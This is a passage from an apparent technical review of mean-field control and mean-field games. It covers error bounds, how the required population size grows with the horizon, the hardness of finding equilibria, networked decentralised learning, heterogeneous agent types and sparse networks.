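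The condition no longer includes the policy's reaction to μ because Bayraktar and Kara consider only the policy that is optimal from every distribution. If chance pushes the population off course, the agents continue with the best plan from where they are. The loss then depends on how much the push changes the best achievable total, not on how much it changes the agents' actions.

The constants can still be large. For γ = 0.5, the bound on the loss in the small network is about 16/√N. The total cost is never more than 2, so the bound is uninformative for fewer than 64 computers, and it takes 2.56 million computers to guarantee a loss below 0.01.

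Their experiment suggests that the rate itself is realistic. Each taxi is in a high-demand or a low-demand zone and can stay or relocate. The planner wants 40% of the taxis in the high-demand zone, where demand is more likely to drop if many taxis are there. K is 1.3 and γ is 0.7, so the condition holds, and the loss fell roughly like 1/√N as the number of taxis increased.

If γK is 1 or more, the lowest achievable total cost can be extremely sensitive to the starting distribution. In one of Bayraktar and Kara's examples, a share m of the population in state 0 becomes m² in the next step, whatever the agents do. If everyone starts in state 0, everyone stays there, but if 99% start there, the share falls to 98%, 96% and 92% over the first three steps and to 8% after eight. Here K is 2, and for γ of 1/2 or more, the change in total cost can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the starting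 distribution.

### How many agents a long horizon needs

The small computer network can behave similarly. Suppose one computer out of 1,000 is infected and none defends itself. In the infinite-population model, the infected share rises from 0.1% towards 80%. In the real network, the infected computer recovers with probability 0.2 in each step and infects about one other computer per step on average. In about one case in eight, the infection dies out by chance, so the infected share falls to zero instead of rising towards 80%.

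Adding more computers doesn't make this less likely if the outbreak still starts with one infected computer. It only delays the point at which it matters. The model's infected share becomes large after about 12 steps with 1,000 computers, and after about 24 with a million. For the forecast to stay accurate, the number of computers, N, has to grow exponentially with the number of steps forecast.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that no general theorem for mean-field games can avoid this exponential growth. In their main example, agents repeatedly gather on the left or the right, and a small majority on one side attracts a larger majority the next time. An infinite population stays evenly split. In a finite population of N agents, an initial imbalance of order 1/√N grows about fivefold every two steps, until everyone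 is on the same side. For a million agents, this takes roughly nine steps.

The equilibrium policy for the infinite population assumes an even split. When the split is uneven, a selfish agent gains by deviating, and its total gain grows in proportion to the number of steps H. To prevent this, the number of agents N must be at least of order 2^H.

The implications for a planner are less clear. No action can stop the majority from growing, so a planner faces the same imbalance. If the planner values an even split, the infinite-population model predicts a reward that N agents can't achieve, but no other policy would do better. The model can therefore be far off in predicting the reward and still produce a good policy.

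Yardim and colleagues construct games with discounted rewards and no deadline in which a selfish agent's possible gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)), for discount factors γ above about 0.71. An error of order 1/√N halves when N quadruples, but halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents for γ = 0.9 and 6 × 10²⁰ times as many for γ = 0.99.

The usual 1/√N rate holds again if one step of the population dynamics never increases the distance between two distributions. The gain from deviating is then at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³ √N). But if γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, N must grow by a factor of a million to keep this bound the same.

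A large N also doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find. Yardim and colleagues prove that computing one is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary N-player game, a problem that most researchers expect has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for games with two time steps and transitions that don't depend on μ. The result doesn't apply directly to mean-field control, because a planner looks for a maximum instead of an equilibrium. But Yardim and colleagues also prove that it is just as hard to find a distribution that stays constant under a given policy, a problem that involves no selfish choice. Planners who optimise long-run rewards, as in the previous section, need such distributions.

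### Acting without seeing the population

Bayraktar and Kara point out that agents can follow a policy that depends on μ without observing the whole population if they all know the model and the initial distribution, follow the same policy, and face no common noise. Each agent can then calculate the population flow by itself, as the planner did for the timetable, and the agents don't need to communicate after agreeing on a policy.

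In a finite population, the calculated μ differs slightly from the real one. If 80 out of 100 agents again start in room 0, each agent calculates an even split after the first step and stays where it is from then on. The real imbalance averages about 3.5 percentage points and never goes away. For γ = 0.9, this adds about 0.35K to the expected total cost, where K is now the penalty weight in that example, or 0.035K with 10,000 agents. If agents observe the real μ instead, they correct most of the imbalance within a few steps.

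Bayraktar and Kara's general bounds don't show this advantage. If the model is exact, the bound on the loss is the same whether the agents observe μ or calculate it. If the agents have learned a slightly wrong model, the part of the bound that comes from the model's error is 1/(1 − γ) times as large for agents who observe μ as for those who calculate it. These are only upper bounds, so the actual losses may be ordered differently.

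Sharing one policy can also reduce performance in a small population. In another of their examples, two agents in the same state would do better in different states. With individual roles, one moves and the other stays, so they separate at once. With a shared policy, the best they can do is each move with probability 1/2, which leaves them in the same state half the time. Bayraktar and Kara's bounds include this loss because they compare the shared policy with the best that N agents could achieve with individual roles and full information.

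All these bounds assume that the agents share one model and one policy. Agents that learn from their own experience may end up with different models. Even with the same model, they can pick different optimal policies that work badly in combination, as in the earlier example where 75% of the population ended up in one state. Having only one optimal policy prevents this mismatch, but agents may still learn different models.

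Suppose half the agents in each room have wrongly learned that moving isn't worthwhile. They stay, and the others in room 0 move with probability 0.375, so the share in room 0 falls from 80% to 65%. Agents who calculate μ won't notice the difference from what they expected. Those willing to move believe the split is even, and the rest believe that 80% are still in room 0. If they all observed μ, those willing to move would see that 65% are in room 0 and gradually bring the share down to 50%.

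### Learning from neighbours

Agents who can't see the whole population may still be able to ask those nearby. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, let agents on a grid exchange information with everyone within a certain radius. The agents learn during one continuous run, without a central computer and without resetting the population. They use the network for three things:

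- They combine what they and their neighbours see to estimate μ.
- They collect their neighbours' rewards to estimate the population's average reward, which is what they need to maximise. Each reward carries the identity of the agent that earned it, so that no one counts it twice.
- They exchange policies. Each agent tries out its newly trained policy for a few steps and broadcasts it together with the reward it earned. The neighbours then adopt one of the policies they have received or keep their own, with a preference for high rewards.

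The experiments used 500 agents, each with its own neural network, and one round of communication at a time. In two of the six tasks, the agents had to gather in one place, and in the other four they had to spread out. Benjamin and Abate compared the networked agents with agents that learned alone and with a central learner, which copied one arbitrary agent's new policy to every agent.

Agents that learned alone hardly improved in any task. In the four tasks that required spreading out, networked agents did better than the central learner at every radius, and small radii generally worked best because they kept the policies more varied. In the two gathering tasks, networked agents beat the central learner only if the radius was more than 60% of the grid's diagonal.

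The central learner was a weak baseline because it never checked whether the policy it copied was good. A central learner that tested several candidates first would share much of the networked agents' advantage. Benjamin and Abate's tests also indicate that most of the benefit came from exchanging policies, and less from estimating μ and the average reward. In these tasks, the transitions didn't depend on μ, and a policy could do well without information about it. The experiments therefore don't show how well agents can estimate μ when they need it.

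Exchanging policies can also work against the planner, because agents rank policies by the reward each agent earned for itself. On Pigou's two roads, always taking B has the lowest cost at the planner's even split, so this policy would spread until everyone was on B. Benjamin and Abate prove that networked agents improve faster than agents who learn alone. For tasks that require spreading out, their proof excludes such failures by assuming that the gain from a better policy always outweighs the loss of variety, which they call a strong assumption.

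### Different types of agents

Mean-field models assume that agents are interchangeable. If there are a few types of agent, such as office computers and servers, the planner can record a separate distribution for each type and give each type its own policy. Mondal and colleagues proved error bounds for cooperative populations of this kind in 2022. However, the table of distributions grows quickly with the number of types. With four states and shares in steps of 5%, there are 1,771 possible distributions for one type and about 3.1 million combinations for two.

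A rare type can also make the approximation worse. In a network of 10,000 office computers and 25 servers, the sampling error is of order 1% for the office computers and 20% for the servers. This doesn't matter if a server affects the others no more than an office computer does, because servers make up only 0.25% of the network. But if every computer depends on the share of servers that are working, the 20% error affects the whole network. A single very influential agent, such as a central bank, doesn't average out at all, so the model has to include it separately.

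### When neighbours matter more

A distribution also doesn't record who is connected to whom. Suppose 10,000 computers form a ring, and each can infect only the two next to it. If one is infected at the start, at most 21 can be infected after ten steps. The mean-field model, in which every computer can reach every other, predicts about 350. Adding computers to the ring doesn't improve the forecast, since each one still has only two neighbours.

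Sometimes the planner can restore the mean-field model by making an agent's location part of its state. The distribution μ then gives the infected share in each district. This works if every district is large and its members mix freely, but the sampling error now depends on the size of a district. If 10,000 computers are spread evenly over 100 districts, the error within each district is of order 10% instead of 1%.

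When agents are sparsely connected, methods that use the network's structure are a better choice. Each agent needs to consider only those within a few links, because influence fades with distance. Gu and colleagues note that the data these methods need can again grow exponentially with N if the network is dense. The mean-field approximation works best in dense networks, where each agent is affected by the combined behaviour of very many others.
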